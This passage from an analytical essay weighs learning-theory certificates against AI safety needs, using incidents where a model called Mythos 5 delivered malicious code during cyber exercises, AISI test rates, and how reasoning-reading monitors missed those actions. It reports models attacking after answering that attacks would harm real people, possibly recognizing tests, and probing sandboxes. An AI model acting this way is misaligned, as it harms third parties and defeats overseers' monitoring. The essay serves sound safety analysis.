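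These are interventions, so they provide stronger evidence than most generalization measures do. But they show only that more of a certain kind of training reduces a certain behaviour in the scenarios tested, and Anthropic still could not identify a root cause. Mild forms of the biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end, which suggests that reinforcement learning was not rewarding it, though that would be an obvious guess.

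### Right answers and wrong actions

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether asking an agent what it would be wrong to do predicts how it will act. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier progress, because the full record no longer fits in their context. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or questioned it directly.

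After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people, although this result depended somewhat on the question's wording.

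Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. None of the theories above predicts how far training on short exchanges carries over to day-long tasks, though such a prediction would be very valuable here.

The newer models look much better in AISI's simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may recognize the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

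Both explanations fit the scores, but they predict different behaviour outside the test. More runs of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct, whatever the confidence level. The critics seem almost entirely right about explanation. No general theory predicts how a model trained by reinforcement learning will act in an unfamiliar situation, and developers can't yet make up for this with experiments.

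### What safety arguments rest on instead

Developers have to argue that their systems are safe enough anyway. Anthropic bases its argument partly on how its models behaved during the incidents. They kept to the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. Anthropic also considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack, and points out that its public models have safeguards that the exercises lacked. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts and employees so that METR can conduct its own investigation.

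A developer could also argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This needs neither a certificate of good behaviour nor an explanation of it, because such a model is safe in that respect whatever it is inclined to do. The weakness of the argument is that it expires as models improve, and AISI's scenarios contain a small example of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as not being able to carry out the attack. Its perfect score was therefore partly a measure of ability. (The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated.)

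Other measures are meant to limit the damage if a model does behave badly. Anthropic now runs real-time monitors that halt a training or evaluation run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and AISI has tightened the security of its tests.

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A generalization bound could be one piece of that evidence. But containment can work without such a bound, even if no one understands why a model behaves as it does.

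Anthropic relies on several layers of protection and expects each of them to fail sometimes. This works best if the layers fail for different reasons, but in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's faulty argument that it was in a simulation caused both its alignment training and one of Anthropic's monitors to fail. The monitor reads a model's reasoning along with its actions after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

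### Can we certify the parts?

Defenders of certificates can reply that it is enough to certify monitors, filters and judges, which have narrower tasks than a whole agent. Lamb and colleagues show that non-vacuous certificates for such components are possible. Their judges were small, but a small judge can oversee a much larger system.

This is a good reply, and the incidents suggest how it might work. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers it ships with its public models, which it turns off for these exercises, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Even if we treated those three as a random sample, they would certify only that the classifiers miss at most 63% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's simulated exercise could provide a larger test, because Mythos 5 produced about 123 harmful runs in it. If a frozen classifier stopped every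 one of them, we could conclude with the same confidence that it misses at most 2.4% of such runs.

That certificate would cover harmful runs by Mythos 5 in that simulation, and a new agent would require a new sample. This matters a great deal for monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitor that missed almost everything Mythos 5 did had flagged about half of the actions Claude Opus 4.7 took during its attack, so a certificate based on the older model's transcripts would have been badly wrong for the newer one. A developer that repeated the calculation for each release might notice such a drop before relying on the monitor.

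Theory can certify a fixed component of a frontier system on a stated set of inputs, often with a simple held-out test, so critics overstate their case if they mean that it certifies nothing. How much this adds to the safety of the whole system depends on what happens when the component misses something, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### A young science

Another reply is that the theory is young. Simon and colleagues, who proposed learning mechanics, point out that deep learning became successful only recently, and that researchers have put little effort into its theory compared with other sciences. They also expect useful "local theories" of parts of a language model's behaviour, at different scales, well before a theory of the whole.

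In a LessWrong exchange about this reply, a defender drew an analogy to people before the Second World War who feared that the sun would destroy the earth. Physics at the time could explain only a small part of what happens inside a star. The defender argued that it would still have been wrong to conclude that physicists were on the wrong track, because their partial tools eventually led to an adequate theory.

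The critic answered that those physicists had already achieved more. They knew what the sun was made of, had a good idea of where its energy came from, and could relate a star's mass to its brightness and temperature. Deep learning's scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, data and model size, are comparable to the last of these. Its counterparts to the first two, accounts of what training builds inside a network and how that produces capable behaviour, are still rudimentary.

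The two were not far apart on policy, since the critic also wanted much more research on theory. After reading further, the critic became more positive about one line of work, the study of very wide networks that led to the rules for transferring learning rates between models. That work had built up results over several years and made predictions that experiments confirmed. This seems a fair correction to the harsher versions of the charge. But it doesn't change the answer for someone who has to decide this month whether to deploy a system, because the confirmed predictions are about how to train networks, not what the trained models will do.

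### Can we do without a general theory?

Safety may not require a general theory. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and disconnecting a network doesn't require learning theory. Ordinary engineering also seems to reduce the problem. In Anthropic's tests, biased reasoning has generally become less common in newer models, even though the company was not tracking it closely until it investigated the incidents.

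This is probably the best reply for the systems of 2026. But isolation is practical mainly for training and testing. Customers want agents that can send messages, install software and spend money, and those agents must be connected to the real world. Trial and error works only if people notice the errors. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never run a test exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four.

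Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific failures it found, but it regards robustly aligning far more powerful models as an unsolved technical problem.
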